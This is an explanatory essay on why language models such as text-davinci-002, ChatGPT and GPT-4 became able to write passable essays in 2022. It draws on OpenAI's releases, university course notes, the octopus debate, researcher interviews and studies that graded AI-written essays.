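# Why language models became able to write essays in 2022

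## What changed between the start of 2022 and March 2023

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. At the start of 2022, university courses described such programs as fluent but unreliable. On 30 November, OpenAI released one as a free chatbot, ChatGPT, and by December some teachers were giving its essays passing marks. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. People still disagree about why language models became able to write essays when they did, partly because OpenAI described its 2020 model in detail but said very little about the later ones.

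### From predicting text to answering a request

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, its makers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described one such model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and the English Wikipedia.

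Pretraining alone produces a base model, which only continues text. On its page for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI describes such models as able to generate language but "not trained with instruction following".

The text that a user gives the model is the prompt. Take the prompt "Write an essay on the causes of the First World War." A person reads it as an order. For a base model it is the start of a document, and the documents in which such a sentence occurs are often homework sheets and old exam papers, where the next line is another title. The output could well be this (the titles are invented):

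> Write an essay on the consequences of the Treaty of Versailles.
>
> Write an essay on the causes of the Russian Revolution.

The same base model may be able to write the essay. If the prompt is instead a title, an author's name and a first sentence about Sarajevo in June 1914, the most likely continuation is the essay's second sentence, and then its third.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a real example of this behaviour. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting the pattern that would hold "if this was text on a random webpage".

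Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, gave GPT-3 a set of standard language exercises whose prompts ended with the word "Answer", then ran the same exercises with only that word deleted. On most of the datasets, the share of outputs that they could read as an answer at all fell steeply.

Users of GPT-3 worked around this with few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would continue the pattern. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly when the prompt held only an instruction and the question, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, another quiz set, going from no examples to many raised its score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, by any means, is called elicitation.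 A low score can result from either poor elicitation or a missing ability.

Few-shot prompting suits quiz questions better than essays. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, including both prompt and output, which is enough for dozens of questions with answers. To prompt it for an essay this way, each example would have to be a whole essay, and one or two would have filled much of that space.

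Further training can make such devices less necessary. Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on examples of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. Training then rewards the language model for outputs that the second model scores highly. After either kind of tuning, a request for an essay is much more likely to produce one.

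### The models in order

OpenAI's names for its models are confusing, and the dates matter to the argument.

| Date | Model | What it was | Size and computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (davinci) | Base model | Published |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | GPT-3 with instruction tuning | Size as for GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | New base model, text and code | Unpublished |
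| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 with instruction tuning | Unpublished |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 with RLHF | Unpublished |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model with RLHF for conversation | Unpublished |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | New model with RLHF | Expressly withheld |

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in detail, including the number of layers, the share of each source in the training text, the computation used, and results for seven smaller versions. They also reported that people had difficulty telling its short news articles from ones written by humans. It did poorly on other tests, including some that measured reading comprehension and some that required judging whether one statement follows from another.

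On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid service that lets developers' programs send prompts to its models. Earlier versions had been available there in beta for more than a year. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT models have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ only in their tuning on human data. The API versions differed slightly from the paper's models. OpenAI noted that they came from a "similar but slightly different training method", and Ye and colleagues, citing the company's later documentation, describe text-davinci-001 as tuned on written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score, without reinforcement learning.

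The next step probably mattered most for essays, but it attracted little notice. In March 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, which it described as the "latest versions of GPT-3 and Codex" (Codex was its line of programming models) and sold at the same price as their predecessors. The announcement was mainly about two new functions, inserting text into a document and editing existing text. OpenAI's documentation later placed both models in a separate GPT-3.5 series, with code-davinci-002 as the base model for the others.

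Little is known about what made the new base model different. Its training text included billions of lines of source code alongside ordinary language. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a customer asked whether the new model had 175 billion parameters, like the old one. The reply did not answer this. It said that the company could not share the exact size of the dataset, but that text-davinci-002 had been trained on additional data as recent as June 2021. GPT-3's web text came from 2016 to 2019. Ye and colleagues drew the link from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as a dashed line in their family tree of the models, because the documentation doesn't specify how their training differed.

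A year later, OpenAI wrote on its GPT-4 page that it had spent two years rebuilding its whole training system, had designed a supercomputer for it with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, and had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run". This suggests that GPT-3.5 was pretrained from scratch rather than adapted from GPT-3. The page doesn't give GPT-3.5's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

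Two releases then came within three days. On 28 November 2022 developers got text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. OpenAI told them by email that it produced higher-quality writing and was better at long pieces. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) compared how the old and new models answered a question about which frameworks could be used for the server side of a web application, and the pros and cons of each. The older model named three frameworks and said that each had pros and cons. The newer one explained the pros and cons of each framework in turn, which is a considerable difference for anyone hoping to get an essay from a one-line request.

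Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002. Scale supplied the human ratings for the tuning, so it had an interest in the result, and its samples were small. It found that text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer than text-davinci-002 did from identical prompts. It also had both models label 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the newer model scored 87.2%, slightly below the older model's 91.6%. With no examples, it did far better than the older model, and about as well as the older model had done with four. Much of the gain was therefore that the newer model needed fewer examples in the prompt.

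ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022 (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023). In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, tuned for conversation from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI outlined the tuning and listed the model's faults, starting with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", but did not give the model's size or the amount of computation behind it. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that developers could pay to use from March 2023, did worse than text-davinci-003 on a few tasks. They suggested that a smaller model might be the reason, but this is an outsiders' guess.

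With GPT-4, OpenAI made nondisclosure its stated policy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its charts of performance against computation use a scale on which GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can't work out the absolute amount of computation from them. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complaining that OpenAI was proudly "disclosing *nothing*" about the contents of the training set.

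### How sudden the change was

The public did experience the change as happening within months. To someone who had last heard of language models in early 2022 and tried ChatGPT that December, its abilities seemed sudden. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), writing eleven days after the launch, found those abilities well beyond what many researchers had expected from their impression of the original GPT-3, but that model was by then two and a half years old.

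The change was more gradual for paying developers. A closely related model, text-davinci-002, had been on sale since March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists a training data cutoff of June 2021 for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which is consistent with their sharing a base model. It also lists a limit of 4,097 tokens per request for text-davinci-002, twice what GPT-3 could handle and more than enough for a short essay.

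OpenAI's own staff did not regard the November releases as a leap. Leike said that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than the model underneath. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the team did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". They had some reason to be modest in public, and "closely related" models are not identical. The comparison of web frameworks above shows that the spring model could give a much thinner answer to the same question. Still, a patient user with a good prompt could probably have produced a passable essay with text-davinci-002 in April 2022.

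GPT-4, released in March 2023, brought large gains in law and several sciences. In OpenAI's table of exam results, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and GPT-4 scored around the 90th. But both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and 2 out of 5 on each of two Advanced Placement English exams, which American pupils take for university credit. Those grades are coarse and could hide some improvement, but the main advances in essay writing seem to have come by the time ChatGPT was released.

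### Three explanations

One explanation is scale, in a broad sense that includes better training as well as larger models and more data. On this view, GPT-3.5 wrote better than GPT-3 because of its pretraining. The new training system and the newer, more varied text are both consistent with this, and in the GPT-4 report OpenAI attributed that model's exam results mainly to pretraining. The weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI has not published the figures, so nobody outside the company knows whether GPT-3.5 was larger than GPT-3 or used more computation.

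In its January 2022 post on InstructGPT, OpenAI itself offered a rival explanation, that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. OpenAI argued that tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. If that is right, GPT-3 could in some sense already write essays in 2020 but did not do so reliably when asked.

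Another possibility is that the models changed only modestly during 2022 while access to them changed a great deal. Until 30 November, the best models were available through a paid interface for programmers. After that date, anyone could use one by typing into a web page. If so, the public gained access to an ability that a small number of customers had already been using.

These explanations can all be partly true because they concern different stages of the same product. A student who handed in a passable essay that December needed a base model capable of writing it, tuning that made the model write it on request, and a web page for making the request. Tuning also achieves more with a better base model, so their separate contributions need not simply add up.

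The order of the releases allows some rough comparisons. GPT-3 and InstructGPT differ only in tuning. The models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had the same kind of tuning but different base models, and Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-001 weaker than the GPT-3.5 models on most tasks. This is evidence that the base model mattered, although the tasks were short exercises, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and none was an essay. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT came from the same series and were released two days apart, and the clearest differences between them were the conversational tuning, the price and the web page. These tests can no longer be repeated on the original service because OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for retiring GPT-3 and the text-davinci models from its API.

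## What university courses and researchers said before and after ChatGPT

Teaching material with a known date can partly substitute for new tests of the withdrawn models, because a lecturer who wrote notes in January 2022, unlike a researcher looking back from 2025, did not know what would happen that December.

### GPT-3 as Stanford taught it in January 2022

The computer scientist Percy Liang gave the first two lectures of CS324, a new Stanford course on large language models, on 3 and 5 January 2022, according to the course's *Calendar*. The notes are web pages, which someone could have revised later, but the newest model in their opening table is DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, which fits the dates. In the second lecture, Liang went through GPT-3's results task by task, following the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. GPT-3 was by then more than a year and a half old.

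The notes for that lecture of Stanford CS324 start with prediction itself, measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ (1/L) × Σ log(1/pᵢ) ]

Here L is the number of tokens in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. The expression in brackets is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on a standard set of Wall Street Journal articles, far better than any earlier model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 1.92, compared with a previous best of 8.63.

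Liang also warned that a model can predict text very well on average and still be unable to write a readable page. If a good model began to output junk 5% of the time, its perplexity would rise by only about 5%, but a 600-token essay would contain about thirty gibberish tokens.

For the other tasks, the notes compare GPT-3 with the best specialised systems, most of which had trained on large sets of labelled examples. The scores below are percentages correct, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure based on overlap with a human translation.

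| Task | GPT-3, no examples in prompt | GPT-3, with examples | Specialised system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | not given | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (questions typed into Google) | 14.4 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (questions typed into Google) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| German to English translation | 27.2 | 40.6 | 40.2 |

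GPT-3 had not been trained for any of these tasks, so Liang found the results impressive even where other systems did better. He summed up its performance as "a passable job on average". He called it mediocre on two newer tests, one of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and the other of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its arithmetic worked surprisingly well, though not perfectly. It could also use an invented verb after a one-line definition. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote "We screeged the tree with our swords." The notes end with the statement that no one knows why this works.

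The lecture's closest example to an essay was a news article, which GPT-3 wrote from a headline and subtitle. The prompt also had to include earlier articles as examples, because a headline alone did not give the model enough context. People asked whether a human or a machine had written such articles were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. For one article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% correctly guessed that it came from a machine. So by January 2022, students at Stanford were learning that a model from 2020 could write short pieces of prose that passed as human. This test was easier than a teacher's, because the judges only had to say who wrote the article, while a teacher also asks whether it is true and whether the argument holds.

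### The courses that followed

In February 2022, in the same course, Sang Michael Xie lectured on adaptation, which means turning a general model into one for a particular task. The course calendar lists three methods for that day: probing, fine-tuning and lightweight fine-tuning. Liang had introduced all three in January as methods that use labelled examples of the task. The calendar had no separate lecture on training a model to follow requests in general, although OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default less than three weeks before Xie's lecture.

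By autumn 2022, Princeton's graduate seminar COS 597G included training with human feedback. Chen (2022), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, told students that the oldest paper they would read was four years old and that most came from the past year or two. Her opening slides divide the course into four parts. The first three cover what the models are, how to use and adapt them, and their data, scale and risks. Training with human feedback is in the fourth, "Beyond Current LLMs" (large language models), along with models that retrieve documents and models for code or images. By then, OpenAI's customers had been using models tuned on human data for most of the year.

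For their final project, Chen's students could either train a medium-sized model themselves or evaluate one of the largest, such as GPT-3 or Codex, to understand its "capabilities, limitations and risks". She scheduled the presentations for 5 December. ChatGPT went online five days before that date.

The following spring, Wallace (2023) listed "Prompting ChatGPT to solve projects 1-3" among the coming homework in *Overview and Transformer Language Models*, a lecture given in Berkeley's CS288 on 13 March. Students had been writing programs for those earlier course projects, and he apparently thought a well-worded prompt might now do that work. The slides give no results, so they are evidence only of what a well-informed teacher expected. Wallace also listed instruction tuning and RLHF among the ordinary ways of adapting a model. He told the class that language modelling, once a component of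 translation and speech recognition systems, was now perhaps the most important task in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language.

In *Wrap-up!*, the last lecture of Illinois's CS447 that spring, Hockenmaier asked why large models, which her slide calls the "billion-parameter gorilla(s) in the room", work so well. Under that question she asked, in brackets, whether they "actually work well" and how anyone would know. She gave two reasons. The first was size, meaning training data, computation and parameters. The second was training with people in the loop, which she called very helpful, especially at scale. Specialists already knew both reasons, and she didn't estimate in her slides how much each contributed. She also put question marks next to GPT-4's size.

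The change in emphasis between the two pairs of courses shows that by spring 2023 teachers treated tuning on human feedback and simply asking a model to do the work as routine, though both had been marginal a year before. It can't measure how much the models improved, because the courses also differed in scope and the lecturers had different interests. CS324 and COS 597G were specialised courses on large models, while CS447 was a general course in NLP.

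### Which limits fell and which lasted

The limit that most clearly disappeared was the need to guide a model with examples. In the introductory lecture of Stanford CS324, Liang asked GPT-3 "Where is Stanford University?" and got the full sentence "Stanford University is in California." He wanted a more precise answer that wasn't a full sentence. He got "Stanford" by first giving GPT-3 two solved examples, MIT with "Cambridge" and the University of Washington with "Seattle". Liang said this ability to pick up a task from the prompt went beyond what researchers had expected to be possible.

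A year later the examples were often unnecessary. Popp, who reported on the University of Pennsylvania's response to ChatGPT in spring 2023, described how Ethan Mollick, a professor at the university's business school, used it to write an essay. Mollick asked in one sentence for an essay making four points about human error, and ChatGPT wrote three paragraphs that Popp found cogent but generic. He then asked for an academic tone, a clear example, an ominous ending and at least seven paragraphs. The new version had the example and the ominous ending but only six paragraphs. ChatGPT still did not follow plain requests exactly, but it followed them well enough to be useful to someone who had no idea how to build a prompt.

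Coherence over a page is harder to classify. Liang's notes reproduce an article that GPT-3 wrote from the headline "NLP Researchers at Stanford Discover Black Holes in Language Models". The article keeps to its subject for well over a hundred words. It explains that a word without a clear meaning drags other words along until the whole sentence collapses, and it quotes a scientist who compares this to pushing in the bottom of a paper cup. GPT-3 could evidently stay coherent at that length in at least one chosen example, but Liang wrote that it was hard to tell from the many public demonstrations of GPT-3 "how reliably they work". Hockenmaier's list of what large models can do begins with "very fluent and cohesive text", with no such reservation. The improvement seems to have been mainly in reliability, which matters more to a student with one essay due than an occasional brilliant result.

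Language models still invented facts after ChatGPT was released. The black-hole article opens by citing a Stanford press release of January 2007 that never existed. When Liang asked GPT-3 who invented the internet, it answered "Al Gore", and he warned that a wrong answer could look right with no way of knowing. More than a year later, Hockenmaier taught that large models have no mechanism to guarantee that an answer is correct, and she listed how to prevent such inventions as an open question. ChatGPT gave Popp a list of articles he had supposedly written, with titles so plausible that he had to check his own archive to be sure they did not exist. At the same university, the astronomer Masao Sako and his students tried ChatGPT on homework problems in analytical mechanics. It gave plausible explanations but got every problem wrong.

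Better writing made these errors harder to notice. Readers have some reason to check clumsy prose, but by 2023 the clumsiness had mostly gone.

### The octopus argument

Some linguists had an objection that went deeper than unreliability. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it gets. By form they meant anything observable, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

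M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. The intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, and Bender and Koller concluded that a learner with only text does not have enough information to work out the intents.

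Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Bender and Koller conceded that the octopus might manage small talk, which only has to be internally coherent. But then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it falls back on something B used to say, like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has two sticks and needs advice at once, and the octopus can't provide it.

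In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all of the sticks. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and Bender and Koller judged this sum to be beyond any pure language model.

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, replied at length in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). The blogger Gwern Branwen had got correct arithmetic from GPT-3 and, after some work on the prompt, reasonable advice about bears. Michael thought that critics who tried the bear problem on newer models had missed the point, because the story was meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to test real systems. He pointed out that Bender and Koller claimed only that *some* sufficiently sensitive test would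 expose a learner that had seen nothing but form. This claim is weak because it doesn't specify the test, so passing any particular one cannot refute it.

Michael mainly criticized the appendix. GPT-2 was trained to continue web text, and a page that mentions a bear attack may well continue with a joke or a news report. Its failure to give good advice therefore did not prove that it lacked the knowledge. Michael called this going "out-of-task". He argued that even a model that reproduced a human being atom for atom would fail a test of factual accuracy if its job was to predict web text. The same reasoning applies to GPT-3 when it continued the moon-landing request with more requests.

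Fluent essays are only weak evidence in this dispute. Thousands of writers have already covered the causes of the First World War, and the reader of a school essay on the subject supplies the meaning, much as A does with the octopus's messages. Bender and Koller can accept that a form-only system could write such an essay and still hold their thesis, and they did not claim in 2020 that language models would be unable to write passable essays. Their aside about arithmetic has held up less well, since GPT-3 could do simple sums within months. ChatGPT is also an awkward test case for both sides, because the argument covers systems trained only to predict text, and ChatGPT also learned from human demonstrations and ratings. These arguably give a model some information like explicit labels for how texts relate, which Bender and Koller conceded could teach some aspects of meaning. Bender was still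 teaching the paper at the University of Washington after ChatGPT came out, to students whose reading questions now mentioned the chatbot.

### Researchers shocked in 2020, shocked in 2022, or not shocked

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history published in April 2025. Several said that GPT-3 had surprised them well before ChatGPT came out. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on problems from his students' dissertations and felt that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He called this a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show with logic questions that GPT-3 had only memorised things, but had to admit to his group that it was more than a party trick. Nazneen Rajani was struck that three or four lines of ordinary language could teach it a new task. Yejin Choi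 was more measured. She judged about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge GPT-3 produced to be good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless.

In an earlier account, based on an interview in early 2023, Popp dates Callison-Burch's first query to June 2021, a year after the release that Quanta's chronology groups it with. Popp also reports that the model could already expand an outline into a five-paragraph essay. If so, a specialist was getting essays from an OpenAI model about seventeen months before ChatGPT. This is some of the more direct evidence that the ability came before the chatbot. But it is a recollection from after the event, it doesn't show how good the essays were, and OpenAI was by then offering early instruction-tuned versions alongside the base model.

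The researchers who describe ChatGPT as the shock talk mostly about its effect on their work. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a large conference the week after the launch, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. Tom McCoy of Yale said that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research. When Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, read a survey of the field in summer 2022, he thought believers in scaling sounded like "nutcases". After ChatGPT came out, he said, many doctoral students who had begun their dissertations had to change direction sharply, though nobody he knew quit. All of this could have happened even if ChatGPT had been only a little better than the models on sale that spring, because what changed for them was which research still seemed worth doing and how many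 other people were suddenly watching.

Christiane Fellbaum of Princeton is the exception, because her shock came from a piece of academic writing. A student handed her a paper with her name and title on it and asked for help with some questions. She leafed through it before class, and everything looked like her own work. Then he burst out laughing and told her that ChatGPT had written it in her style. She says she had ten minutes and did not read every line, so the style convinced her at a glance, but she had no time to judge the argument.

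Others were never persuaded that much had happened. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen thinks the field has followed the same principle since 2013, when researchers began training models on large amounts of text in the hope that this would help with other tasks. She does not think the problem of language has been solved, and she regarded tests of what GPT-3 could or couldn't do as free product testing for OpenAI. Bender calls the turn to chatbots a dead end. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still considers the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, the wrong way to process language, but admits that he did not realise what it could do with enough data. These disagreements are mostly about what counts as scientific progress, so a model could write a passing essay without contradicting Rogers's view.

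Hindsight affects all these accounts, and one of them can be compared with a text from the time. Michael told Quanta that his octopus essay was a "takedown" and that, read between the lines, it was "eviscerating". But in the essay he granted that the argument, carefully interpreted, "holds a lot of value for AI researchers". Both the essay and his later account may be honest, but the account is more combative. Quanta also edited the conversations for length and clarity, and a magazine history of an upheaval naturally favours people who have one to describe. The proportion of shocked researchers among the 19 therefore doesn't show how common shock was in the field.

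For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the study. They chose people from a range of career stages, employers and research areas, and asked them to recommend others. The sample is biased because participants needed at least three publications, most worked at North American institutions, and none had left the field. The interviews also began by asking each person to compare the field at the start of their career with the present, which encourages people to emphasize change.

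Even so, these researchers disagreed about whether there had been a breakthrough. Most thought people were working on prompts or "ChatGPT for X" instead of doing research that might make a fundamental difference. One called such work pseudoscience. Some said that scaling reliably turned more resources into more useful behaviour, and one thought it was very simple once you had the hardware. On that view, the models of 2022 were roughly what people should have expected for the money spent. A minority disagreed and thought that recent scaling had brought new abilities where earlier efforts had met diminishing returns. Some also felt that their colleagues underestimated the engineering needed to train a large model at all.

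## How AI-written essays were graded before and after

Researchers who look back on 2022 tend to judge the models in general, while a teacher marking an essay judges one piece of work. A few teachers had marked machine-written essays well before ChatGPT. A person can raise an essay's mark without any change in the model by rewording the prompt, discarding the worst attempts or editing the best one before the teacher sees it.

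### GPT-3's essays in 2021 and 2022

An early set of marks comes from February 2021, nine months after OpenAI published GPT-3. TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) reported on an experiment by the education website EduRef. EduRef hired a panel of professors to set assignments in US history, law, research methods and creative writing. GPT-3 and a group of undergraduates and recent graduates did the assignments, and the professors marked the papers, which had no names on them.

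GPT-3 got a B-minus for a history essay on American exceptionalism, while the students got a B and a C-plus. It got another B-minus for a policy memo in law, and only one of three students did better. Its paper on the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccines got a C, while the students got a B and a D. It failed creative writing, in which the students got grades from A to D-plus.

GPT-3 passed three of four university assignments almost two years before ChatGPT, though with a good deal of help. Sam Larson, who ran the project, generated two papers for each of the three assignments it passed and submitted the one that looked more like an essay. He told TNW that the choice was easy because the other paper usually just restated or lengthened the prompt. For the story, he had to start GPT-3 off with "Once upon a time", and one of the two promising results described the same scene over and over. EduRef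 also lightly edited the papers for length and repetition but did not change the facts or grammar.

Restating the prompt is typical of a base model, but OpenAI was already offering early instruction-tuned versions in beta, and TNW doesn't specify which version Larson used. Either way, the B-minus reflects both GPT-3's writing and a patient editor's work. EduRef called the study exploratory, and four assignments are too few to support much more than tentative conclusions.

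Some teachers gave the models to their students instead. *How to cheat on your final paper* (Fyfe, 2022) describes a class in which undergraduates had to "cheat" on their final essay by weaving in text from GPT-2. Fyfe submitted the paper in September 2021, so the class took place before then. Because each essay mixed the student's writing with GPT-2's, a mark for it would not measure what GPT-2 could do alone. The assignment shows that a teacher who knew these systems saw them at the time as a source of passages for a student to work into an essay.

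A year later, students were using GPT-3 without being asked to. Peritz (2022), in *A.I. Is Making It Easier Than Ever for Students to Cheat*, warned on 6 September that the technology was probably already in American classrooms. In October, Motherboard's *Students Are Using AI to Write Their Papers* quoted two students who said they had used it. One, a first-year biochemistry student, had been asked for homework to name five good and five bad things about biotechnology. The student gave the model roughly the same question and said the answer would earn an A. Homework that used to take two hours now took twenty minutes.

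The other student, who was in the last year of high school that spring, had the model write a whole essay on world affairs. The essay lost points for citing no outside sources. The student also learned that plagiarism software would not flag the model's writing.

Both students used pseudonyms, and nobody checked their grades. People whose machine-written homework had failed were also less likely to tell a reporter about it. But the dates are plausible, because OpenAI was selling instruction-tuned models by that spring. If the high-school student's account is right, the student handed in the kind of essay that text-davinci-002 could probably produce that April.

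The tool was less useful to people who already wrote well. In autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, Krause had English majors at Eastern Michigan University write up to 750 words on any topic with GPT-3's help. He reports in *The “AI” Writing Project* that some of them, "perhaps most", thought using it was more work than it was worth, while others got interesting advice from it. He didn't report any marks. Third- and fourth-year English students can write 750 words on a topic of their choice without much trouble, whereas the biochemistry student wanted to get through homework they considered busywork.

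### Durham and Abu Dhabi

The first strong marks came within weeks of text-davinci-003's release. Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022), in *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, tested the model on the exam for Physics in Society, a module at Durham University in England. The exam consists of five essays of at most 300 words each, on questions such as whether Kuhn or Popper describes physics more accurately. They generated fifty answers and arranged them into ten submissions, which five markers graded independently. The average mark was 71 out of 100, and the individual markers' averages ranged from 69 to 73.

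In Britain, 71 is a first-class mark, the highest class of degree. But the module's usual average is also 71, so the model did about as well as a typical student. Yeadon and colleagues noted that the best students still outscored it, and that the bottom third would have had a significant incentive to hand in its work instead of their own.

Yeadon and colleagues' experiment involved less human help than EduRef's. They did not edit the text, and they rejected an answer only if it was too similar to an earlier one, but they did adjust the prompts. The model sometimes answered the original exam questions briefly, so they added phrases such as "Write a long and detailed essay on". For a question about the most important advance in natural philosophy between 1100 and 1400, the model kept giving the scientific method as its answer. To get different answers, they named a candidate in the prompt,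 such as Jean Buridan's work on impetus. They pointed out that a student would need to have heard of Buridan to do this. The humans also chose the answer in these cases, and choosing a defensible one is part of what such a question tests.

The comparison with students was also rough, because Yeadon and colleagues used past averages for the module rather than the marks of students who sat the same exam. They left it to a later study to test whether markers could tell the machine's submissions from students'.

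Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues avoided most of these problems in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023). In January 2023, they took ten questions from each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi and pasted them into ChatGPT word for word, with nothing added. They generated three answers to each question, pressing "Regenerate response" until the wording differed, and did not select the best. They mixed these with three randomly chosen student answers. Three graders per course then marked all six sets. The lecturers had instructions not to tell the graders that a machine had written any of the answers.

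ChatGPT matched or beat the students in nine courses. These included Introduction to Public Policy, Climate Change, and Management and Organizations, but also Data Structures and a course on civil engineering materials. (The paper's discussion gives the number as 12, but the results list nine.) In the other 23 courses, its grades were significantly lower. It lagged furthest behind on questions involving mathematics, and factual knowledge was the only category of question in which it beat the students. On questions that called for creativity, it averaged 7.5 and the students averaged 7.9.

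This is some of the best evidence of what ChatGPT could do for a student who just copied and pasted, and it makes ChatGPT look less capable than Durham's evidence does. Many of the questions involved code, equations or short factual answers, so it isn't purely a test of essays. The essay marks were also less reliable than the others. Graders agreed poorly in six courses, four of them based on essays. If three people with the same rubric and a model answer disagree about an essay, a single B-minus from one panel is weak evidence.

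### The sceptical markers

Some teachers thought ChatGPT's essays weren't passable. In Motherboard's *ChatGPT Is So Bad at Essays That Professors Can Spot It Instantly*, Darren Hicks, a philosopher at Furman University, described one that a student had handed in on Hume and the paradox of horror, which was clear and confident but wrong. He said he had never seen this combination before, because students who plagiarise are usually desperate and produce something terrible. If he hadn't known the material, he would have thought the essay was good. Another professor got an essay on Judith Butler whose sentences each made some sense but made very little sense together. Bret Devereaux, a historian, complained of platitudes and thought that if ChatGPT could pass an exam, the exam was probably flawed.

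These professors caught essays because they were bad, so they may have missed good ones, as Motherboard conceded. Hicks himself expected ChatGPT to "nail" a question about the major themes of *Hamlet*, which many web pages already discuss. His complaint is compatible with the marks in Durham because the quality of an essay depended heavily on how much other people had already written about the exact question.

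Help from ChatGPT did not reliably improve students' essays either. In *Better by You, better than Me?*, Bašić, Banovac and colleagues (2023) divided 18 master's students in forensic science at the University of Split, in Croatia, into two groups of nine with equal grade averages. Both groups had four hours to write 800 to 1,000 words in Croatian on the advantages and disadvantages of biometric identification, and one group could use ChatGPT. Two teachers marked the essays without knowing who had written them. On a scale where an A is 4 and a D is 1, the students with ChatGPT averaged 2.00 and the others 2.39. The students with ChatGPT also took almost as long as the others, 172 minutes against 179.

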